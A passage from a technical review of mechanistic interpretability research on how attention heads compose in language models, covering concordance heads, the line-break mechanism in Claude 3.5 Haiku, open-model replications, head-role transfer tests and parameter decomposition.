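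The researchers traced the answers back to a feature for plausible properties when the banana was said to be yellow, and to a feature for discordant statements when it was said to be red. Both features receive their input from "banana", and the input features alone didn't explain why one prompt led to "plausible" and the other to "discordant". The difference lay in which heads carried the connection. The researchers call the heads that carried it in the yellow case concordance heads, and those that carried it in the red case discordance heads. They found no clear evidence of the more obvious procedure, which is to work out the colour of a banana and then compare it with the stated colour.

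QK attribution showed that these heads check the stated colour against the object in the attention score itself. Features for the stated colour enter the query, and features for "banana" enter the key. The pair of yellow and banana raises the attention scores of the concordance heads and lowers those of the discordance heads, while the pair of red and banana does the opposite. A concordance head then turns what it reads at "banana" into a signal for a plausible property, and a discordance head turns it into a signal for a discordant statement.

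To test this, the researchers edited the queries of these heads on the yellow prompt, suppressing a feature for yellow and adding one for red. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". In other experiments, the scaled output of a single concordance or discordance head was enough to change the answer. Changing "No" to "Yes" took a larger edit than the reverse. Kamath and colleagues suggest that several concordance heads may check different aspects of a statement, and that all of these checks must pass for the model to answer "Yes", whereas one clear mismatch is enough for a "No".

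The edit is good evidence that the answer depends on what these heads compare, but it doesn't fully exclude the expected procedure. An earlier layer could have worked out the colour and stored "yellow" at "banana". The same heads could then compare the stored colour with the stated one, and changing yellow to red in their queries would still flip the answer. The attributions are evidence against this, since they show features for the banana in the keys and no clear sign of a computed colour. This evidence is weaker, because a dictionary of features can miss something that the model uses. A test on the key side would be more decisive. The researcher could replace the key at "banana" with one from a prompt about a fruit of another colour, and separately edit only the part of the key that encodes a colour, if there is one.

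The same heads also seem to check sums. For "18+5=23?", their scores depend on a query feature for numbers spaced 5 apart and a key feature for "5". If the sum is 18+6, the key contains "6", and the contributions change sign. Again the researchers found no clear evidence that the model first computes the correct total. It seems to recognise that 23 fits a series that increases by 5 and to check whether 5 was the number added. This procedure would give the same answers as addition on these two prompts, but might not on others.

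The weights also provide some evidence of this division of labour. The eigenvalues of W_QK tend to be positive for the concordance heads, which favours keys that resemble the query, as in the induction heads of Elhage and colleagues. They tend to be negative for the discordance heads, which favours keys that differ from the query. Kamath and colleagues call their account preliminary because they don't know how many kinds of properties these heads can check.

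### Can a flexible mapping make any algorithm fit?

An interchange intervention depends on a mapping between the variables of an algorithm and the activations of a network. Researchers often train this mapping so that swapping activations produces the answers the algorithm predicts. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under certain assumptions, if the mapping can be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm that solves the task fits any network that solves it.

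The main assumptions are that no two inputs lead to the same activations at any layer and that, for each possible output, every layer has some activations that would produce it. A complex enough mapping can then in effect carry out the algorithm itself, by identifying the input from the activations, calculating whatever variable the algorithm needs, and choosing new activations that lead to the required answer.

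The two candidates for the matching task give a simple illustration. Suppose a network really follows Candidate 2, which computes `first` but never uses it. A researcher who favours Candidate 1 could define the missing variable as

```
second = [first = result]
```

Her definition gives `second` the correct value on every ordinary input. On the source from before, `first` is 1 and `result` is 0, so `second` is 0. She then changes `first` to 0 and keeps `second` at 0. Her definition requires `result` to become 1, and the answer becomes 1, as Candidate 1 predicts. But the swap worked only because the mapping also changed `result`. Geiger and colleagues use this pair of circuits to ask whether such a translation should count.

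Sutter and colleagues show that this can happen in practice. They used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters and a one-variable algorithm for the indirect-object task. The variable records whether the first or the second name is repeated. With a non-linear mapping, they reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% on held-out examples in models with random weights, which can't do the task at all. Testing on held-out sentences of the same kind is therefore not enough to expose an overly flexible mapping.

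Linear mappings, by contrast, came close to perfect accuracy in the 410-million-parameter model only after full training, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task. Sutter and colleagues accept that allowing only linear mappings removes the problem. But they object that this restriction is itself an assumption about how networks encode information, and some small networks are known to encode it non-linearly.

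Geiger and colleagues reply that whether a network implements an algorithm always depends on which class of translations is permitted, and that the choice of class should depend on what the explanation is for. They report that in a network trained on the matching task, researchers couldn't assign the variables of Candidate 1 to individual groups of neurons, but rotating the activations was enough to reveal them. They also wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet found a non-linearly encoded variable that a pretrained large language model uses causally.

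A more specific reason to prefer linear mappings for claims about query-key composition is that a head's query and key are linear functions of the normalised residual stream. If a variable can be recovered only through a complicated non-linear calculation, the head can't use it in that form, and the mapping performs a calculation that the head doesn't. An MLP between the two heads could perform that calculation, but it would then be a step of the algorithm and need its own test.

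The main swaps in the studies of belief tracking and bound words avoid the problem because they copy whole vectors without a trained mapping. But they can only distinguish between procedures that someone has already thought of. For example, if the experiment on the list of things people love had compared only position with word, "pie" could have seemed an unexplained error, although it resulted from a third procedure.

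## What does the whole argument look like in one worked case?

Gurnee and colleagues first used only probing and patching to explain how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines, and made little progress. They trained probes for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of the current position and the line width, and had not thought of separating the two. They also didn't expect to find the width only at newline tokens, and they searched for single directions, although the model represents position along a curve.

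The test texts were prose with the original newlines removed, rewrapped at a fixed width between 15 and 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicts newlines in the right places with high probability, whatever the width. In the main example, the limit is 50 characters and the current line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42. The next word, "aluminum", would add nine characters including the space, for a total of 51, so the model should break the line. If the line is about element 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits because it brings the total to 46.

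### How the researchers found the head

An attribution graph for the aluminum prompt suggested that features for the character count and the previous line's width activated features for the characters remaining. Together with features for the planned next word, these seemed to activate features that predict a newline. Several edges also ran from the previous newline to the prediction. QK attribution showed why the model attended to that newline. The top query feature represented a count of 35 to 50 characters, and the top key feature represented a previous line of 40 to 60 characters.

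The graph therefore showed the researchers the two quantities, the tokens that hold them, and a head that might compare them. Working out what the features meant was harder. Dozens of them seemed vaguely related to newlines, and reading the texts on which they were active did not show how they differed. The researchers understood the features' roles only after measuring their activity on the wrapped texts, where every count and width was known.

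At this point, the sequence of steps was still only a hypothesis from one prompt.

### A curve in six dimensions

A linear probe recovers the character count after layer 1 with an R² of 0.985, but the model represents the count along more than one direction. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream after layer 2 for each count from 1 to 150 and looked for the directions in which these averages vary most. Six directions captured 95% of the variance, and in the first three the averages trace a curve that resembles a helix. A linear probe reads only one direction, but it can still do well on a helix because the position along the helix's axis rises with the count.

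Sparse features describe the same curve in pieces. Each of ten features responds to a range of character counts, and the ranges overlap and widen as the count grows. At "called" in the aluminum prompt, the features for 35 to 55 and 45 to 65 characters are both active. Interpolating between neighbouring features reproduces the curve well. The count is somewhat noisy, since probes trained to pick the exact count after layer 1 have a typical error of 5 characters.

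To find out whether the model uses this subspace, the researchers removed it from one early layer. The loss rose substantially only where the next token was a newline. They then changed the count at the end of the aluminum prompt by exchanging one average for another:

```
a' = a - μ_42 + μ_c
```

Here a is the original activation, μ_42 is the average activation at a count of 42, and μ_c is the average at the new count c. They made this change in three adjacent early layers, at the last token and the one before it, using a count six lower for the earlier token. Changing only the six-dimensional part was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

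These experiments support the claim that the representation has a causal effect, but they don't show which components read it. What it encodes is also a little uncertain, because an average over all tokens at a count of 60 includes anything that usually accompanies that count, such as a larger number of tokens on the line.

### A head that looks for a slightly larger width

At newline tokens, the model has a separate family of features for the width of the line that has just ended. Gurnee and colleagues trained a probe for each width, as they had for each count. They multiplied the count probes by the W_Q of the head from the attribution graph and the width probes by its W_K. Then they compared every count with every width by cosine similarity. Gurnee and colleagues report these results:

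| Where the probes are compared | Highest cosine | Best match |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | about 0.25 | width equal to the count |
| Query-key space of this head | about 1 | width slightly above the count |
| Query-key space of a random head in the same layer | almost no structure | – |

The random head is an important control because it shows that not every pair of query and key matrices aligns these probes. In the head from the graph, a count of 45, for example, matches a width of about 50, so the head should attend to the last newline when the line is nearly full. The same matrices do this for every width. Gurnee and colleagues call such heads boundary heads.

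Like a composition score, this kind of cosine shows only what a head could do, so the researchers also measured how much boundary heads attend to the newline in actual texts. Each head's attention peaked at a particular distance from the end of the line, as the weights had suggested. Together, the weights and attention patterns are good evidence for the rule the heads follow, although neither comes from intervening on the model.

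### The comparison as a rotation

A toy version shows how one matrix can compare two counts. Put every count on a circle, 6 degrees further for each character, and put the widths on the same circle. Let the head's matrix turn the count forward by 5 characters, which is 30 degrees:

```
count i:  c(i) = (cos 6i°, sin 6i°)
width k:  w(k) = (cos 6k°, sin 6k°)

score = (R c(i))^T w(k) = cos(6° · (k - i - 5))
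```

R is the rotation by 30 degrees. The score depends only on k - i, the number of characters left:

| Characters left | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 35 | 65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.87 | 1 | 0.87 | 0 | -1 | 1 |

A count of 45 on a 50-character line and a count of 115 on a 120-character line both leave 5 characters and score 1, so the head doesn't need a separate rule for each width.

If the model stored the count i and the width k as plain numbers along one direction each, the score would be a multiple of their product, i · k. At a width of 50, this product keeps growing as the line fills up and passes the margin, so it has no peak. Different widths can also give the same product, as with a count of 25 on a 100-character line and a count of 50 on a 50-character line. Adding constants to the query or the key doesn't help, because the score is still linear in the count for any fixed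 width.

The circle has a weakness of its own, which is visible in the last column of the table. It repeats every 60 characters. On an 80-character line, the head would respond as strongly at a count of 15 as at a count of 75. A second circle that turns more slowly, at 2 degrees per character, removes this confusion. If r is the number of characters left and the head turns both circles forward by 5 characters, the score becomes

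```
score = cos(6° · (r - 5)) + cos(2° · (r - 5))
```

With 5 characters left the score is 2, and with 65 left it is 0.5. The sum repeats after 180 characters, which is longer than any line in the study. Using two circles takes four dimensions instead of two, and more circles would make the peak sharper. The small bump at 65 resembles the faint secondary peaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku's match between counts and widths. The softmax makes these peaks harmless as long as they stay well below the main peak.

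The model's curve is close to a combination of such circles. According to Gurnee and colleagues, circles explain at most 10% less of the variance than the same number of best-fitting directions. The circles don't capture how the curve stretches at higher counts, where the features cover wider ranges. The resemblance matters for the algorithm because a boundary head needs a linear map that moves every count along the curve to where a slightly larger one was. Rotations do this for circles, but an arbitrary winding curve in six dimensions generally has no such map.

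### Several heads with different offsets

In the toy version, the head's score is 0.87 both with no characters left and with 10 left, so it can't distinguish a full line from one that still has room for a word. A second head with an offset of 15 characters can separate the two cases, since it scores 0 with no characters left and 0.87 with 10 left.

Claude 3.5 Haiku has a similar arrangement. One boundary head on its own gives similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters left. Two other heads in the same layer have different offsets, and the three outputs vary most in different ranges:

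| Boundary head | Characters left at which its output varies most |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0–10 and 15–20 |
| 1 | 10–20 |
| 2 | 5–15 |

Each head's output moves almost along a line as the distance to the margin changes. We would expect this if the head mainly varies how strongly it attends to one newline, because it then writes the same vector at different scales. The sum of the three outputs follows a two-dimensional curve that separates all the distances. Groups of about three such heads occur in several layers.

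After finding one boundary head, Gurnee and colleagues predicted these additional heads because they reasoned that the first head's output was too flat to produce the curve for the characters remaining. The prediction was correct. Successfully predicting heads supports an account more strongly than fitting the account to all the heads afterwards.

They also repeated their two interventions on the characters remaining. Removing the two-dimensional subspace again had a large effect only before newlines. Replacing the average for the true distance with the average for a different distance changed the probability of a newline in the aluminum prompt. So the distance to the margin affects the line break, as the count does.

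### Does the next word fit?

The boundary heads respond to the approaching margin regardless of what comes next. The model has to combine their output with a prediction of the next word, and in the attribution graph this happens late in the model. The graph's most influential feature is active when the next word would overrun the line. It makes a newline more likely and "aluminum" less likely. Its two strongest inputs are a feature for saying "aluminum" and a feature for the approaching boundary. Other features suppress the newline when the next word just fits.

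To see how the model could combine the two lengths, Gurnee and colleagues averaged activations at about 90% of the model's depth, once for each number of characters remaining and once for each length of the next word. The two sets of averages lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces with little curvature. If we treat them as straight lines, a single direction is enough to make the decision. Let r be the characters remaining, n the length of the next word, and a and b two perpendicular vectors of length 1:

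```
x = r a + n b
(b - a)^T x = n - r
```

The result is positive when the word is too long to fit. With a limit of 50, 8 characters remain after "called". "Aluminum" with its space needs 9, so the result is 9 - 8 = 1. "Tin" with its space needs 4, so the result is 4 - 8 = -4.

On real text, a plane derived from the averages separated places with and without a line break with an AUC of 0.91, meaning that a randomly chosen line break scores higher than a randomly chosen place without one 91% of the time. Some of the errors come from the model mispredicting the next word, because the researchers used the actual next word as the label.

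An AUC, like a probe score, shows that the information is there in a convenient form. The attribution graph suggests that the model combines the number of characters remaining with the length of the next word. An intervention supports the role of the characters remaining, but Gurnee and colleagues report no matching intervention on the length of the next word. They also tested whether the model follows a more general procedure, shifting probability to the newline from every word too long to fit. They compared the model's predictions at the end of a line with those for the same text without newlines. The two distributions were quite different, so the model doesn't seem to work this way.

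### How the first two layers count

The model builds the count from token lengths, which the token embeddings already contain. Five heads in layer 0 together provide enough information to predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers reach 0.97. Gurnee and colleagues left out the MLPs because attention heads affect the count four times as much as the MLPs do.

Each of the layer-0 heads makes a rough estimate based on the number of tokens. For the first few tokens of a line, the head attends to the last newline. After that, it spreads its attention over recent tokens. One head, for instance, attends to the newline for about 4 tokens and then covers up to about 8. A token has about 4 characters on average, so the head writes roughly these estimates:

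```
attention on the newline:            4 · 4 = 16 characters
no attention left on the newline:    (4 + 8) · 4 = 48 characters
```

The head then corrects the estimate upwards if the tokens it attends to are longer than average and downwards if they are shorter. Other heads switch at different points in the line of text, so the sum of their outputs changes all the way along it. The output of each layer 0 head lies nearly along a straight line, and the curve forms only when these outputs are added together.

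The model's estimate therefore begins as a token count, and the correction turns it into an approximate character count. On a line of very long words, the quality of the line break would depend on how well this correction works.

The heads in layer 1 make similar estimates, but they also use the count that layer 0 wrote at the tokens they attend to. They read this count through their OV matrices, so this is V-composition, and a search limited to queries and keys would have missed it.

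### Visual illusions

Most of the tests so far edit activations, but one changes only the text. Gurnee and colleagues examined the counting heads in other contexts and noticed that some heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one also attend to "@@" in code listings, where it marks the start of a changed passage. If the account is right, inserting "@@" into ordinary prose should disturb these heads and therefore the line break.

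They inserted the marker into the aluminum prompt without changing the length of the lines. The heads did attend to it, and the model no longer predicted the newline as before. The effect was fairly specific. Of 180 two-character sequences inserted at the same places, most lowered the probability of a newline only moderately from its original 0.79, and the newline usually remained the top prediction. The few that strongly disrupted it were mostly related to code, such as ">>" and "}}". Sequences that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to disrupt the prediction more.

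This correlation could also arise because symbols from code make the model expect code, where lines don't have to end at a fixed width. A second experiment makes this explanation less likely but doesn't exclude it. When the researchers asked the model which of two lines was shorter, "@@" also distorted its answer, regardless of the order of the options. The model chose correctly when the text after the marker was itself longer than the other line, as we would expect if it started counting at the marker. In the aluminum prompt, however, it remains unclear whether the marker changes the count of the current line, the width of the earlier ones, or both.

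### The count in open models

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a closed model, so other researchers can't repeat these experiments on it. Several groups have looked for the same structure in open models instead. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and tested how often models predicted the newlines, then trained probes for the count:

| Model | Newlines predicted correctly | Best probe R² | Best layer |
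|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 family | 12.3–19.7% | 0.363 (GPT-2) | 6 |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 0.744 | 3 |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 0.724 | 6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 0.852 | 5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 0.868 | 11 |

In the models with good probe scores, the average activations again follow a smooth curve. Size does not explain the differences, since the largest GPT-2 model does far worse than the smaller Pythia-410m. T-Tech suspects the training texts matter more.

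The two Pythia models also show that how well a model encodes something can be a poor guide to its behaviour. The smaller one had a slightly better probe score but predicted far fewer newlines. Every Gemma-3 model in the comparison predicted at least 63.9% of the newlines, although the probe for the one whose activations T-Tech examined reached an R² of only 0.491.

Because every line has about 150 characters, the character count and the characters remaining always add up to about the same number, so a probe for one is also a probe for the other. In Claude 3.5 Haiku the best probes were in the first two layers, but here they never were. Some of them may therefore recover the characters remaining after the model has compared the count with the line width. Testing texts with several widths would separate the count from the characters remaining.

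In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) add causal evidence for Llama-3.1-8B. They found a helix-like curve in layer 5, and removing its three dimensions sharply increased the model's errors at every width they tested. Removing three random dimensions had almost no effect.

They then trained the model to make this helix more regular, without telling it where the newlines belonged. This reduced the average error in the position of its first line break from 13.5 characters to 7.3. Ordinary training on the newlines reduced it to 4.6. But when Todd and colleagues copied only the improved helix into the original model, the error fell only to 12.9. So although the model needs the count to break lines well, a cleaner count alone barely helps. The helix training must have improved something else too, possibly the parts of the model that use the count, but the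 paper's experiments don't examine any boundary heads.

Chaudhari's *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* follows the count through training in a small transformer trained on lines of one fixed width. Removing the count's subspace had no effect early in training, but did more and more damage as the curve formed. Because all the texts had the same width, however, a model could do well by learning the count at which lines end, without a head that compares two quantities.

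### The twist in open models

Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, come closest to testing the boundary heads' operation elsewhere. They studied two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3-4B on four kinds of ordered quantities: the nesting depth of brackets, the indentation of Python code, the position in a table, and the size of numbers. For every head, they calculated how much the query matrix rearranges the average activations for the different values:

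```
twist = 1 - corr(distances before W_Q, distances after W_Q)
```

The distances are those between all pairs of averages. A twist near 0 means that the matrix roughly preserves their relative positions. The highest values were these:

| Task | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets | 0.033 | 0.060 | 0.131 |
| Indentation | 0.214 | 0.331 | 0.803 |
| Table rows | 0.215 | 0.135 | 0.237 |
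| Size of numbers | 0.210 | 0.288 | 0.724 |

In Qwen3-4B, the heads with the strongest twist for indentation kept the levels largely in order, with a rank correlation of at least 0.77. For number size, the correlation was at most 0.23, so the heads scrambled the order of the values. Bassi and Tomar liken the indentation heads to those in the line-break study.

The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the twist score can't detect the operation that makes a boundary head useful. In the toy version, the head rotates the whole circle of counts. Rotation preserves all distances, so this ideal boundary head would have a twist of 0. The offset between one quantity in the query and another in the key distinguishes the head, but Bassi and Tomar measure only one quantity, on the query side. A direct replication would multiply count probes by W_Q and width probes by W_K in an open model and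 look for a match just off the diagonal.

For each quantity, Bassi and Tomar also patched the activation along the three main directions, using components from a token with a different value of that quantity. For indentation in Gemma-2-2B, this lowered a probe's accuracy from 0.93 to 0.43, while patching random directions had no noticeable effect. The conference abstract calls such results causal confirmation. The full paper claims only "informational concentration, not behavioral causality", which is the better description because the experiment measures the effect on a probe and not on the model's output.

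### Links that nobody has tested

The weakest point in the line-break study is the link from the count to the boundary heads' attention. Gurnee and colleagues changed the count in the residual stream and, separately, the characters remaining. Both edits affected the newline prediction, but this doesn't prove that the count acts through the characters remaining. Changing the early count while holding the boundary heads' attention weights fixed would test this.

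Inserting a different count into the boundary heads' queries alone would test the rule as well as the link. Suppose a line is 60 characters wide, the count is 40, and a head responds most strongly with 5 characters left. Changing the count to 55 should increase the head's attention to the newline, but at 75 the attention should fall again. A head that only responded to high counts would attend at least as strongly at 75 as at 55. Raising both the count in the query and the width in the key by 30 characters should change little, because the distance between them stays the same.

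Less is known about the width. The model seems to measure each line with a partly different set of heads from those that count the current line, but Gurnee and colleagues did not study how it combines the widths of several lines. It might take the longest line so far, or an average that favours recent ones. Both rules give the same width for evenly wrapped text, but for lines of 70, 50 and 50 characters, the first gives 70 and the second something closer to 50. The model may also never compute a single width. Each newline holds the width of its own line, so a boundary head could compare the count with several of these widths at once, and the softmax would weigh the results.

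The final decision also needs more explanation when the next word consists of several tokens, because the model has to estimate the length of the whole word before it has produced the first token. Gurnee and colleagues expect some additional mechanism for such words. They did not study how the model decides when several words of different lengths are plausible. They have published attribution graphs of a line-break prompt for Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B, which others can use to start looking for this mechanism and the boundary heads.

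## Is a head's role stable, and is one head the right unit?

Researchers usually name a head based on its behavior on one kind of text. Saying that "the boundary head reads what the counting heads wrote" assumes that the boundary head has one job, keeps that job on other texts, and shares it with no other head. Experiments from 2026 cast doubt on all three assumptions.

### One head with several jobs

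The line-break study found heads that measure the width of a finished line by attending from one newline to the previous one. Luger and colleagues examined one of these heads on general text and found that it is the same head that links the two tokens of a split year. It also links the pieces of long words. In "interpretability", for example, it attends from "ability" to "interpret".

These behaviours look different to a person, but the head might process them in the same way. To check, Luger and colleagues collected the token pairs for which the head writes its largest outputs, and looked for the directions in which its queries, keys and outputs vary most. The queries, keys and outputs each formed separate clusters, one for each behaviour, so they are fairly confident that the head does several unrelated things. They haven't run a stricter test, which would split the head into three heads,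 each with one behaviour, that together reproduce the original.

Such a head can still be useful to the model because it writes in many dimensions, so later layers can read its line widths and ignore the rest. But the mixture makes the evidence harder to interpret. A composition score covers everything the head can write, so a high score might come from the link between the parts of a year rather than from line width. Ablating the head removes all three behaviours, and only the damage that depends on newlines is evidence about line width. "This head measures line width" is a reasonable description of what it does at newline tokens, but not of the whole head.

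A head's label can also be too narrow. The strongest examples in general text for the head that selects the correct option in multiple-choice questions included no such questions. The head seems to find and copy whatever content the model has marked as relevant, for instance in a dialogue. The features that mark this content are nearly perpendicular in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix maps them close together. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has one general function, but they looked at only a handful of examples and have no description precise enough to test.

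A rule that works almost perfectly on test sentences may describe only part of what a head does. The head that attended from "Ivory Coast" to a token with Zambian features also responds to lists of cities. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each placed five cities in one country, though one was foreign. In 98% of these sentences, the head attended from the country's name more to the foreign city than to any of the others. But in ordinary text, many of the head's strongest examples did not clearly fit this rule, and some had nothing to do with places.

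### Does a head's output keep its meaning in another prompt?

In *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Philip Quirke tests role claims by moving a head's output from one prompt to another. He studied Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, in versions trained to follow instructions, on five kinds of task: arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of digits, dates and clock times. The title's first three terms stand for separate tests:

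- A head is necessary if setting its output to zero harms one kind of task more than the others.
- It is decodable if a simple probe can tell from its output which task or operation the prompt requests.
- It is reversible if, after the ablation, restoring its original output in the same prompt repairs the damage.

The necessity screen covered 18 combinations of model and task, including a control task of factual questions. In 13 of them, it found a set of five heads whose removal mainly harmed the intended task. Probes on these sets identified the task with 0.76 to 0.93 accuracy.

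To test reversibility, Quirke restored the head's output at either the prompt's tokens or the answer's tokens. Repair at the prompt's tokens suggests that the head acts before the model starts to answer, so later layers might use its output to determine which operation to perform. To test this, he inserted the output from a source prompt into a target prompt that required the opposite operation. If the output carries the operation, the model should answer the target prompt using the source's operation.

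None of the heads passed. These are the single heads whose damage he could repair at the prompt's tokens:

| Model and task | Head | Damage repaired | Change in log probability of the source answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, clock times | 0.0 | 82% | +1.209, but +1.338 in the control |
| Llama, digits | 0.5 | 100% | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparison | 8.11 | 95% | -0.21 |
| Llama, comparison | 6.4 | 104% | -0.02 |
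| Mistral, dates | 25.12 | 102% | +0.001 |
| Mistral, comparison | 8.1 | 95% | no more specific than the control |

In Qwen, moving the output of head 0.0 from a prompt about adding hours to one about subtracting them made the source answer more likely, but the control shows that this effect isn't specific to the operation. The source answer became even more likely when both prompts asked for the same operation, and answers in the wrong format also became more likely. The output therefore seems to carry the general context of the source prompt, which is plausible because a head in the first layer can read only the tokens and their positions.

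Qwen's most important head for arithmetic, 23.12, failed to qualify as an "arithmetic head" for another reason. Restoring its output at the answer's tokens undid all the damage from ablating it, so the head helps mainly while the model is producing the answer. In a larger test, ablating it eliminated about 9% of the correct answers in arithmetic, but up to 10% in the other tasks.

Some heads may still carry an operation despite these failures. The full transfer test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and computation task, with 25 prompts per task, and many of its results have no confidence intervals. It is also unclear whether the method could detect such a head. In Qwen, adding a known task direction to the residual stream raised success from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. In a small model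 trained for the purpose, a similar intervention did override the prompt, but only one of three training runs produced a compact signal.

An extension to two-step sums such as (a + b) × c tested a direction in Qwen's residual stream instead of a head. The direction separated addition from subtraction well, but adding it switched the answer to that of the other operation in 0 of 32 trials each way. The 95% confidence interval for each success rate extends up to 10.9%, so this rules out a large effect, but only for one model and the place where Quirke intervened. For one of the two switches, the edit hardly affected the output, which makes that zero less informative. A second form, (a + b) + c, gave the same result. The attempt to repeat the test in Llama failed before any intervention.

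Claims about query-key composition usually require only that a later head's attention depends on what an earlier head wrote, not that the earlier head's output means "subtract" wherever one inserts it. Some outputs do keep their meaning between closely matched prompts, as those of GPT-2's inhibition heads did in Wang and colleagues' swaps. This is compatible with the stress test's result, because those outputs identify something in the text, whereas the stress test was a test for a portable operation.

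### When other heads take over

Removing a head can also make it look less important than it is if other heads compensate, as they did for the name movers in the indirect-object task. For a simple example, suppose the correct name leads by 4 logits. Head A contributes 3 of them, a backup head B contributes 0.5, and the rest of the model contributes 0.5. When A is missing, B attends more strongly to the correct name:

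| Intervention | A | B | Rest | Lead | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 | – |
| Remove A | 0 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 3.4 | 0.6 |
| Remove A, freeze B's attention | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Remove A and B | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

Head A contributes 3 logits in the intact model, but an ordinary ablation gives it an importance of only 0.6. Removing B alone lowers the output by 0.5 logits, so each head seems minor, even though removing both lowers it by 3.5.

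To freeze attention patterns, a researcher records every head's attention weights in the intact run and reuses them after removing A. B then can't attend more strongly to the correct name, so the loss is the 3 logits that A supplied. The figure of 0.6 is also correct, but it measures something different, which is how well the model performs without A.

Freezing stops only compensation that works through attention. Layer normalisation may still scale up what remains in the residual stream, and an MLP may respond to the missing output. Path patching excludes more of these routes by also holding the other heads' outputs fixed.

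The other drawback is that freezing the reader's attention also removes any effect of query-key composition. To measure that effect, a researcher should let the reader's attention change and freeze only the other heads, as Kamath and colleagues did in the "Aunt Sally" experiment.

If the heads in a group can replace one another, ablating them together will lower the log probability of the correct answer by more than the sum of their separate effects. The five heads selected for Llama's digit task did not show this pattern in the stress test. Ablating them one at a time lowered the log probability by 0.177, 0.137, 0.119, 0.103 and 0.095, a total of 0.631, while ablating all five together lowered it by only 0.545. The effects overlap, which could happen if some of the heads were successive steps on the same route. However, heads outside the group could still have compensated in any of these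 runs.

### Splitting query and key matrices across heads

If several heads share a computation, it may be better to study the parts of the weights that perform it. Parameter decomposition is an attempt to find these parts. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) write each weight matrix of a small language model as a sum of subcomponents. Each subcomponent reads one direction and writes one direction, like a component of the singular value decomposition, but the directions need not be perpendicular, and there can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns.

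Many sums of this kind give the same matrix, so the training has to favour useful ones. A second network estimates which subcomponents matter at each token, and the training keeps their number small. The model's output should stay nearly the same when the other subcomponents are removed, wholly or partly, in many combinations, including those chosen to disrupt the output as much as possible. This discourages subcomponents that each work for only one text, because leaving some of the unneeded ones in place would then spoil the output.

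The query matrices of all heads in a layer form one tall matrix, so a single subcomponent can write to the queries of several heads. Let subcomponent c of the query matrix read along v_c and write u_c, and let subcomponent j of the key matrix read along s_j and write r_j. Leaving out the scaling, the score in head h is

```
score = sum over c, j of (v_c^T x_q) · (u_c^h)^T R r_j^h · (s_j^T x_k)
```

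where u_c^h and r_j^h are the parts of u_c and r_j that belong to head h, and R is the rotation for the distance between the tokens. The middle factor measures how strongly the pair interacts in that head. With two dimensions per head and no rotation, for example, a pair might have these parts:

```
           head 1    head 2
u_c        (2, 0)    (1, 0)
r_j        (2, 0)    (2, 0)
product      4         2
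```

If both subcomponents are fully active, so that the outer factors are 1, the pair adds 4 to head 1's score and 2 to head 2's score. Ablating head 1 would leave part of the computation running in head 2.

Bushnaq and colleagues found such pairs in layer 1 of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. One pair of subcomponents, both active on nearly every token, favours recent tokens in several of the layer's heads. A researcher would normally call head 1.1 the previous-token head, because it gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token. However, ablating the pair's query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had attended to them strongly, whereas ablating any other query subcomponent had no distinguishable effect on this attention.

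The same query subcomponent also interacts with a key subcomponent for punctuation, newlines and some common words. This pair directs attention to earlier boundaries in the text, at different distances in different heads. The ablation therefore affects two behaviours. Subtracting only the first pair's contribution from the scores is a more specific test, and it too removed the attention to recent tokens.

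Other computations stay mostly in one head. A query subcomponent for verbs such as "is" and "seems" interacts with a key subcomponent for "it", mainly in head 1.3 and less so in 1.5.

The heads that attend to recent tokens seem to read largely different information from those tokens through their value matrices, which suggests they aren't simply copies of one another. Bushnaq and colleagues consider this evidence weak. If the value matrices do differ in this way, the heads share a rule for where to attend but retrieve different information, so a backup head that reproduces another head's attention pattern may not reproduce its output.

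Luger and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that they knew of no confirmed case in a real language model of a feature that several heads carry together. This conflicts less with the small model's results than it seems to, because they are looking for a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any single head and becomes clear only across several. They exclude the line-breaking heads because each makes sense on its own. Head 1.1 is also easy to recognise on its own, so the shared pair shows that heads can divide up a computation, but not that this can make the computation hard to recognise in any single head.

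The decomposition is not fully reliable either. The model's output should hardly change when supposedly unimportant subcomponents are missing. After 20 steps of searching for the most harmful combination, the outputs differed by a KL divergence of 0.83 (0 would mean identical predictions). After 320 steps, the divergence reached 40.2, so some of these subcomponents matter in certain combinations.

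### Previous-token and induction heads in GPT-2

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, apply parameter decomposition to GPT-2 small, splitting all 72 weight matrices into 6,144 pieces each. They train the pieces of a matrix together with features of the residual stream, so that each piece is active when its feature is. They also require the active pieces to reproduce the matrix's own output, not only the model's final prediction. They study one prompt from the indirect-object task, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

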